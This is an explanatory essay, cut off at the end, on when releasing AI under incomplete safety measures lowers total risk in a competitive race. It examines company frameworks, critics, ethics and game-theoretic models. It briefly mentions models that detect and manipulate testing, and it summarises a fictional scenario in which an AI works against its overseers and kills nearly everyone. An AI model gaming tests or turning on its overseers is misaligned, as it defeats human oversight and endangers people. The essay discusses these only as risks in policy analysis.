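# When is a partial AI safety approach better than none in a race?

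## What is being compared when a partial safety approach is called better than none?

A partial safety approach is a plan for keeping an AI system safe in some situations, or against some dangers, but it doesn't cover others. The companies that build the most capable systems use such plans. Some of them argue that going ahead with an incomplete plan is better than stopping, because less careful competitors would otherwise take the lead. People who accept or reject this argument often have different comparisons in mind.

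Suppose a developer has finished a system. Its safeguards block the misuse that its staff already know about, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, but do not cover everything the system might do when it works alone for days. A rival with weaker safeguards is about four months behind. The developer can release now, hold the system back while its researchers work on the unexpected behaviour, or hold it back and press for a rule that would also bind the rival. "Careful developer" means only the company with the stronger safety approach, and "rival" means the competitor whose approach is weaker or absent. A "provisional release" is one that the careful developer makes on incomplete safety evidence, but with stated duties and a stated way to end the release.

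### Three ways of being partial

The method in this example has a gap in coverage. As far as anyone knows, it works in the situations its designers had in mind, but it wasn't designed for others. Some such gaps are deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' safety frameworks as typically limited to a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. That focus is defensible, but a company can follow such a framework fully and still release a system that causes other kinds of harm.

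A scheme can also state only part of its goal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers more often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. These thresholds set when staff should act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. So two people can agree that a developer has followed its scheme but disagree about whether the system is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore lists the maximum risk a company will accept among the things a framework should define.

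An approach may also have an adequate goal and coverage but little evidence that it works. A thousand test runs without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about three in a thousand, and that holds only if the tests resemble real use. AI models can behave differently in testing and in deployment, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which complicates any inference from good behaviour in a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

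These gaps need different fixes. More testing helps when evidence is thin, but it does little for situations the method does not address, and it cannot settle how much risk is too much. A safety case is one tool for finding out which gap a scheme has. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and distinguishes it from a company's general safety policy. A safety case concerns one particular system, and its author must present the argument in a form that others can challenge.

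### What makes it a race

Race conditions exist when developers gain by being first and each expects its rivals to continue if it slows down. Both are necessary, because a developer that stood to gain a great deal from being first could still wait if it trusted its rivals to match a pause. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described AI leaders as caught between slowing down, which risks falling behind, and pressing ahead, which risks losing control.

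*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) puts the expectation about rivals into an economic model. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. *D* is how far the more advanced firm exceeds that threshold. While *D* is above zero, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end both their profits, and the risk never falls as *D* grows. Before any disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

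Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior, racing and pacing, and look for when each is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. The result depends on how dangerous it is to outrun the threshold. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and the belief that the rival will press ahead anyway can come true simply because both firms hold it. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before the other responds. The firms in the model care about a disaster only for the profits it would cost them, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also counted the losses to society.

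In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who chose each round between safe development (one step forward) and unsafe development (one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff). Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. The effect of falling behind was less certain, since it was just significant in one version of the fullest analyses and not significant in another. These patterns came from exploratory analysis and the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment offers modest support for the idea that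 one competitor's carelessness makes others careless, but it cannot show how a company would act.

### Four comparators

A comparator is the alternative against which someone judges a system's safety. Four comparators recur in arguments about partial schemes. In the invented figures below, the careful developer's system, released today under its partial scheme, has a 4% chance of causing serious harm within a year.

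| Comparator | Chance of serious harm within a year | Release today (4%) is |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme: the same system without its safeguards | 10% | better |
| The rival's scheme: the rival's system with its weaker safeguards | 8% | better |
| A later release: the same system after six more months of safety work | 2% | worse |
| A common rule: no developer releases before meeting a shared standard | 1%, all systems together | worse |

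The same release is better in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two. The claim that it is "better than none" is true, but it covers only the comparison in the top row. That comparison is also the easiest test of the four, because most safeguards that work even some of the time are better than no safeguards.

Whether the later release is an improvement depends on what happens during the wait. In the example, the rival arrives after four months, so a six-month delay leaves the rival's system alone on the market for two. The wait can also be long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that pauses needs a time of *D*/*g* for safety to catch up, where *D* is how far the firm has outrun the threshold and *g* is the speed at which safety advances. If the firm is past the threshold by three months of full-speed work and safety advances at half that speed, the pause lasts six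 months. Some risk persists throughout because the existing capability does not go away. Policymakers face a version of this problem that the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarises it, a government can act quickly on limited evidence or wait for better evidence and intervene too late.

A common rule changes the question more deeply, because the rival is no longer free to go ahead, which removes the main reason to hurry. But such a rule may not exist. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories evidently thought a general slowdown was worth preparing for, and did not assume the tools for it already existed.

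Real assessments also show that a company can beat its rivals on safety and still get a mediocre mark. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the results of an AI Safety Index published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are a panel's judgement of each company's practices, not a measurement of risk.

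A reasonable rule is to weigh each comparator by how likely it is to come about if the developer holds back. A common standard with no prospect of adoption then counts for little, and so does a rival's release that is only a guess. But the developer's own conduct affects both probabilities. For example, a company that tells legislators a common rule is hopeless makes such a rule slightly less likely.

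### Absolute risk, marginal risk and displacement

Absolute risk is the chance that a system causes serious harm, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds, given the systems others will release anyway. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, observe that marginal risk is generally easier to measure, since catastrophes are rare and their absolute probability is hard to estimate. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer marginal risk, as well as a self-interested one.

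In the example, the absolute risk of the careful developer's system is 4%. Its marginal risk depends on displacement, the extent to which it replaces the rival's system instead of adding to it, so the same system with the same safeguards can lower or raise the total risk. Suppose the rival will release its 8% system regardless. If every user chooses the careful developer's system instead, the total risk falls from 8% to 4%. If the rival keeps all its users and the new system finds others, both risks are present, and the chance that at least one leads to serious harm is 1 − (0.96 × 0.92), or about 11.7%, assuming the two are independent.

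How far one system displaces another varies with the danger. Williams and colleagues ask when a company could weaken its own safeguards to a competitor's level without raising the total risk, which also bears on displacement. Accidents, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed. With deliberate misuse, the total stays level only if attackers know about the competitor's riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. The outlook is worse for loss of control over an AI system, because if one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, two could double it. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the risk of disaster depends only on the most advanced system, so a second one trailing behind it adds no risk. Much of the disagreement about going ahead is over which of these assumptions fits the danger in question.

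Another weakness of marginal risk is that the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that lacks modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. It warns that under the second comparison, each model can look incrementally safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Any test of "no worse" needs a non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials for the largest shortfall against a comparator that the test will accept. If the margin is one percentage point and each release is compared with the previous one, four releases can each pass the test while going from the rival's 8% to 12%.

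Some critics reject judging a laboratory by how much risk it adds to what its competitors already pose. A forum post entitled *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it runs a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its risk over a year is about 11%, whether it is the only laboratory of its kind or one of twenty. This is a strong argument about responsibility but a weaker one about consequences, because a safer laboratory that put a more dangerous one out of business would reduce the danger. Relative standards also have a precedent in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

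### A record from medicine

Drug regulators face a similar choice. In 1992, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to be sold on early evidence, on condition that its benefit is confirmed later. The early evidence usually concerns a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. For cancer drugs, as FDA's *Project Confirm* explains, it has often been whether tumours shrink, while patients care about whether the drug prolongs or improves life. The statute, as quoted in FDA draft guidance, includes a comparator by requiring the agency to take into account "the availability or lack of alternative treatments".

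After approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial to show whether the drug helps patients, and it agrees with the FDA on projected dates for finishing the trial and submitting the report. If the trial verifies the benefit, the drug receives traditional approval. If it does not, the company may withdraw the product, or the FDA may do so after a public hearing. Until the benefit is verified, the FDA does not count the drug as "available therapy", so an unproven drug does not become part of the baseline for the next one. This record is useful because it is long and largely complete. It covers about 300 drugs between 1992 and 2021, by the National Academies' count, with thousands of patients, dated commitments and, in many cases, known outcomes. The comparison with AI is limited because, as *Certified Safe* (2024) points out, a regulator of advanced AI would still need a specific list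 of safety requirements and reliable experiments to show that a system meets them.

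## Why do AI developers say that going ahead can be safer than stopping?

Companies that seek accelerated approval for a drug argue that patients lack a good alternative. AI developers who go ahead on incomplete safety evidence often argue from what their competitors would do without them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Several companies and governments can build powerful AI, and at least one of them will, whatever a careful developer decides.
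2. A careful developer at the front of the field makes the total risk lower than it would otherwise be.
3. A developer that stops alone gives up that influence, while its rivals carry on.

If all three are true, a careful developer that stops leaves the world in more danger than one that continues with a partial safety approach. Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

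Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first reason depends on a race, since the benefits would be a reason to continue even for a company with no competitors. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so the third reason depends largely on what evidence would change the company's mind. He is arguing against a full stop by one company acting alone, and he also wants the field to slow down.

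Amodei claims that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company, whereas the policy compares continuing with pausing alone. A company might have been worth founding and still do better to pause at a particular moment, for instance if rivals have already adopted its best safety methods and would keep using them.

### Replacing a rival and setting an example

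A careful developer could lower the total risk by drawing users away from riskier systems, provided that enough of them switch and that its own progress does not speed up everyone else too much. It also has to offer a competitive product at about the same time as its rival. In the example of a rival four months behind, the careful developer gains little by releasing a safer system if customers abandon it when the rival's arrives. This version of the argument therefore gives a company a reason to move fast.

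The other route is imitation. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market-like forces to get the rest of the industry to follow. Competitors can adopt safety techniques once the company publishes them, and public risk analyses improve outside oversight. Amodei also asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He insists that the phrase does not mean hurrying to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one.

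Imitation can reduce risk even if no customer changes supplier. If the rival copies enough safeguards to cut its chance of serious harm from 8% to 6%, everyone exposed to its system is safer. There is some evidence that companies copy one another. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted similar safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first in September 2023. They add that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This shows considerable influence on company policies and legislation, but it is weaker evidence about risk, because a company can copy a framework's form without its substance. The recruitment story is also limited as evidence because it rests on Amodei's own account.

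Amodei admits to a "real tension", since a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. He notes that a company that is behind can still set an example to some extent, though less powerfully. This weakens the third premise, because a developer that holds a system back for a few months does not lose all its influence, and holding back may itself be a practice for others to copy. Rivals can now copy Anthropic, which has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

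### From a promise to pause to a case for proceeding

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, did not depend on what its competitors did. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready in time.

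The commitment had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that more advanced AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle, although few people outside the company seem to have read it that way.

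Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept the automated filters, limits on access and other protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It said it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

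Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of protection for future models and could lower it if competitors did less. It now begins with a lower level and promises to raise it only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Both policies could lead to the same safeguards if everyone had perfect information, but when information is poor, the starting point tends to determine the outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

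The current version, 3.4, dates from July 2026 and sets out what Anthropic must do if it relies on marginal risk. Its periodic Risk Reports must always estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Further duties apply if the company finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its low marginal risk. It must then report:

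- what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it did to warn the public and to encourage appropriate regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. These duties make it harder for the company to use the argument without admitting it. But the approval covers a report that appears every three to six months, not each new model. The policy also sets no level of absolute risk above which marginal reasoning becomes unacceptable.

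### When Anthropic has promised to delay

Version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

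| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
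| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind | None specific to this situation | No |

The bottom row describes the situation developers usually have in mind when they say that stopping would be dangerous, and it matches the running example. With a rival four months away, Anthropic probably lacks a secure lead. Because the rival's safeguards are weak, Anthropic would not have to match a strong field and would find little to copy. Even a comfortable lead produces only a limited delay, because the duty to wait ends when the lead does. The idea that a leader should use its lead to work on safety is sensible. But a competitor's secrecy can prevent this, because the company has to wait only if it has clear evidence that nobody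 else is close.

Anthropic is still free to pause. In its policy, the company states that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in cases the commitments do not cover. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it had always been free to pause and had only made this clearer. The pause in general release shows that this freedom has some practical value. A commitment to pause would be more useful to outsiders because they could plan around it and object if the company broke it.

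It is also unclear whether the commitments about highly capable models already apply. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the automated-research threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had said in its newest model's documentation that it did not think that model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that these statements can both be true, because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model. However, the filing does not identify the future models or give their expected dates, so an outsider cannot tell whether a highly capable model is imminent.

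### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case where another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements for the type of danger that system poses. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

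Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer uses them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't say how it would decide that too few had done so.

All three companies accept that one developer's restraint is worth less when others show none, but they limit their use of this premise differently. OpenAI's exception requires confirmation that a rival has already acted, while Anthropic's case for continuing can rest on what rivals are likely to do. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the less careful developer, so it cannot just copy that developer's standards. But if the worst competitor becomes more careless, OpenAI could relax its safeguards and still keep its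 promise. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse does not loosen when competitors become more careless. Of the three companies' statements, Google DeepMind's contains the least that outsiders can check.

### Every developer can think it is the careful one

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, led a public attack on Anthropic's position. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges. The Center's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

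The list of signatories is good evidence of broad distrust, but the signatories do not share a view of what Anthropic should do instead. They include Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, identifies Verdon with e/acc, a movement for faster technological progress. Some others run or helped found competing AI companies.

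Their conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is a claim about absolute risk, and it could be true even if every rival were worse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be the best available alternative and still fall short of what the situation requires. Anthropic's argument relies only on the comparative claim that it is safer than its rivals. Critics therefore have to show either that this claim is false or that being safer does not justify going ahead.

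The industry's history gives some reason to doubt this argument. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Some of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, intending to put more weight on safety. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023 after suggesting that a "truth-seeking" AI might be the best path to safety. Each group could tell itself that the field needed a more responsible competitor, and the result was three companies racing one another. A developer's belief that it is careful is therefore poor evidence that it is, since it would probably believe this either way.

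The argument also has no natural stopping point, because it applies equally whether the careful developer's system has a 4% or a 40% chance of causing serious harm, provided the rival's is worse. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrates this problem. Researchers at a fictional American company find evidence that its most advanced AI is working against them, while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one ending, the company's overseers continue because of the competitor, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and regain control. The endings are invented, so they are not evidence that slowing down would work, but the scenario shows how a rival close behind can outweigh almost any warning if decision-makers consider only who would otherwise win.

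Amodei's best answer is the Race to the Top. Unlike displacement, it does not require rivals to be reckless, and the field becomes safer if they copy good practices, even if the company overrates itself. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Those sacrifices are better evidence than good intentions, though an outsider would want to know how large they were. Anthropic also scores higher than OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's index, but its lead is too small to give much support to an argument that depends heavily on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals.

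### A judge with a financial interest

A company that decides whether its own continued development is good for the world has an obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's has become unusually large. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that its public share offering on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the documents for that offering, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The conflict matters even if everyone is honest, because the argument for going ahead depends on estimates that leave plenty of room for judgement, such as how close a rival is and how weak the rival's safeguards are, and in each case one answer is worth a great deal of money to the people judging.

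The additional approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main internal safeguard against this. Mowshowitz doubts its strength because the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The policy also requires the company to seek an outside review of any Risk Report that covers highly capable models and omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, but observe that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest ways to reduce this discretion without much burden on the company, such as setting minimum staffing for safety goals or requiring board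 approval for any model above a certain capability level.

Since then, Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei proposes requiring them by law across the industry. The evaluation group METR has also published reviews of the company's risk reporting. These steps address the criticism that nobody else can examine the evidence, but the company still has the power to decide. It has at least used that power against its short-term commercial interest. In October, Mowshowitz took the share documents to mean that, apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic paused general release on its own.

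### What a revised commitment is worth

The critics' remaining complaint is that Anthropic abandoned a promise when it became hard to keep, and the timing invites suspicion. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have required a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out that the threshold had been crossed was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the requirement.

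Defenders see the same events as evidence that the old policy was doing harm. If declaring a model dangerous would force a company to pause, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model is not dangerous yet. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the justifications for the change. They considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the front and its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the marginal risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly, give its reasons and publish more about its models. They prefer the last option, and they came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it.

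This is a reasonable defence of the decision. It also counts against the signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", at least for the pause commitment, because the company publicly explained why it removed that commitment. "Quietly" better describes the November threshold decision, which Zinner found in an amended securities filing but for which he could find no separate announcement.

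Even an honest revision has drawbacks. Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. Imitation could then spread weaker commitments as well as good practices. Anthropic's remaining commitments also lose some credibility. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead would apply when the company had the most to lose by delaying, yet the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. A competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint therefore has good reason to give that promise less weight.

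### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers discussed a version of this argument long before AI companies adopted it. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. A simple count of consequences seems to favour taking the job, but Williams thought it left out George's integrity, the connection between his actions and the convictions he lives by.

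George resembles a careful developer, but he would do good by working more slowly than the person he displaces. A leading AI company has to work about as fast as its rivals, and Amodei concedes that its lead speeds up the field. The case for George is therefore stronger than the case for the company, unless the company's example or safety research makes up the difference.

Jonathan Glover examined such excuses more generally in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He judged them by their consequences and argued that people who use them tend to overlook some, such as the chance that taking part may make others more willing to do the same. He also attacked the idea that a very small contribution does not count. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit plainly harms someone by stealing a whole bowl.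 If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, yet the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm.

This bears on marginal risk, which each developer in a crowded field could describe as negligible. But the example does not settle the claim about replacement. A bandit who knows that someone else will take the same bean if he doesn't can say that his theft leaves the villagers no hungrier. If he is right about that and about the effect of the example he sets, Glover's focus on consequences gives him some excuse.

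Derek Parfit offered a reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Two AI companies that each continue because the other will are in a similar position. Each may be right about the other, but they are still jointly responsible for a danger they could have avoided together.

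Parfit's reply defeats the excuse that going ahead makes no difference, but careful developers usually claim that their participation makes the outcome better. If a system with a 4% chance of causing serious harm actually replaces one with an 8% chance, the developer is not like the second gunman, and whether the safer system replaces the other is a question of fact.

Even then, joint responsibility gives each developer a reason to work for an agreement or a law that would let all of them stop. Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is one of collective action, as Anthropic says, the company should push harder for regulation than it seems to have done. Amodei has since proposed legislation that fits this argument, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The company's earlier lobbying was less convincing. Mowshowitz thought that a draft Anthropic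 bill, leaked in October, was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

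## Under what conditions does going ahead lower total risk?

A careful developer makes the world safer if it replaces a riskier rival. But it may also speed the rival up, run its system alongside the rival's, or ruin a chance for everyone to hold back. An invented example shows how large these effects must be to outweigh that benefit. Suppose the rival's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the careful developer's carries 12%. These figures are higher than the earlier one-year figures because they cover a whole race to build very powerful AI. Suppose also that the careful developer leads half the time if it takes part.

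### A break-even calculation

We first assume that only the leader's system matters, perhaps because it takes all the users. If the careful developer stays out, the rival leads and the risk is 20%. If the careful developer enters, the risk falls to 16%, halfway between 12% and 20%.

Let *r* be the rival's risk, *a* the careful developer's risk and *p* the chance that the careful developer leads. The gain from entry is *p*(*r* − *a*), here 0.5 × 8, or four percentage points. If one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds *d* points to both systems' risks, entry lowers the total only while

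*d* < *p*(*r* − *a*).

The haste makes every race more dangerous, but the careful developer wins only half of them. With an eight-point safety advantage, going ahead therefore lowers total risk only if the haste adds less than four points. The limit is lower if the developer overrates its own safety. If its real risk is 17%, for example, the limit falls to 1.5 points.

Whether entry lowers total risk depends heavily on whether only the leader's system matters. If both systems run and either can cause a catastrophe independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.88 × 0.80), or 29.6%. Releasing the safer system then adds nearly ten percentage points to the risk. Reality may lie between these two cases. Suppose both systems come into full use with probability *m*, and otherwise only the leader's matters. If the careful developer has an even chance of displacing the rival, entry raises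 total risk once *m* exceeds about 29%.

Staying out may also lead to a better outcome than a rival running alone, such as a common rule. If staying out creates a 20% chance of a rule under which the risk is 5%, the risk of staying out is (0.2 × 5%) + (0.8 × 20%), or 17%. Entry then lowers the risk by one percentage point instead of four. Only the increase in the rule's probability from staying out should count. If legislators are just as likely to adopt the rule with the careful developer in the race, the possible rule is not a reason to stay out.

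| What entry does | Risk if the developer enters | Risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it an even chance of leading, and only the leader matters | 16% | 20% |
| Also adds 3 points to both systems' risks | 19% | 20% |
| Also removes a 20% chance of a common rule | 16% | 17% |
| Adds the 3 points and removes the chance of a rule | 19% | 17% |
| Puts both systems in use, with independent risks | 29.6% | 20% |

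A modest speed-up and a modest loss of political opportunity are each tolerable alone, but together they make entry harmful. The calculation also leaves out the danger that a partial scheme falsely reassures others, so that they relax. Nobody can look up these quantities for a real company, so theorists have built simplified models of races to study what affects them.

### Why a careful leader may not stay careful

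*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams choose how safe to be under pressure from their rivals. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and picks a safety level between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A weak team can therefore compensate for its low capability by taking more risk. The teams' "enmity" ranges from zero, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

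Suppose every team can see the others' capabilities. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety, and will do so if it values a risky win more than a safer win by the leader. In equilibrium, the leader adopts the most safety it can without tempting the runner-up to do so. That level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of one. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the winner avoids disaster only 10% of the time. The careful developer's risk *a* in the break-even formula therefore rises as a rival gets closer.

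More teams and more information tend to raise the total risk. The table shows the model's results for full enmity, when teams' capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the advantage a team gains by abandoning safety altogether.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
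| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team with many rivals is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from its own corner-cutting, yet cutting corners still improves its chances. Information about where teams stand raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning without taking risks, and a leader that sees a close rival has to respond. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that the team with the highest score always wins. When luck matters more, information can also make a race less intense, because teams that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete.

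*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a player develops either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is *s* times as fast. The first to finish takes a large prize, and players who tie share it. A player that always develops unsafely loses everything with probability *x*.

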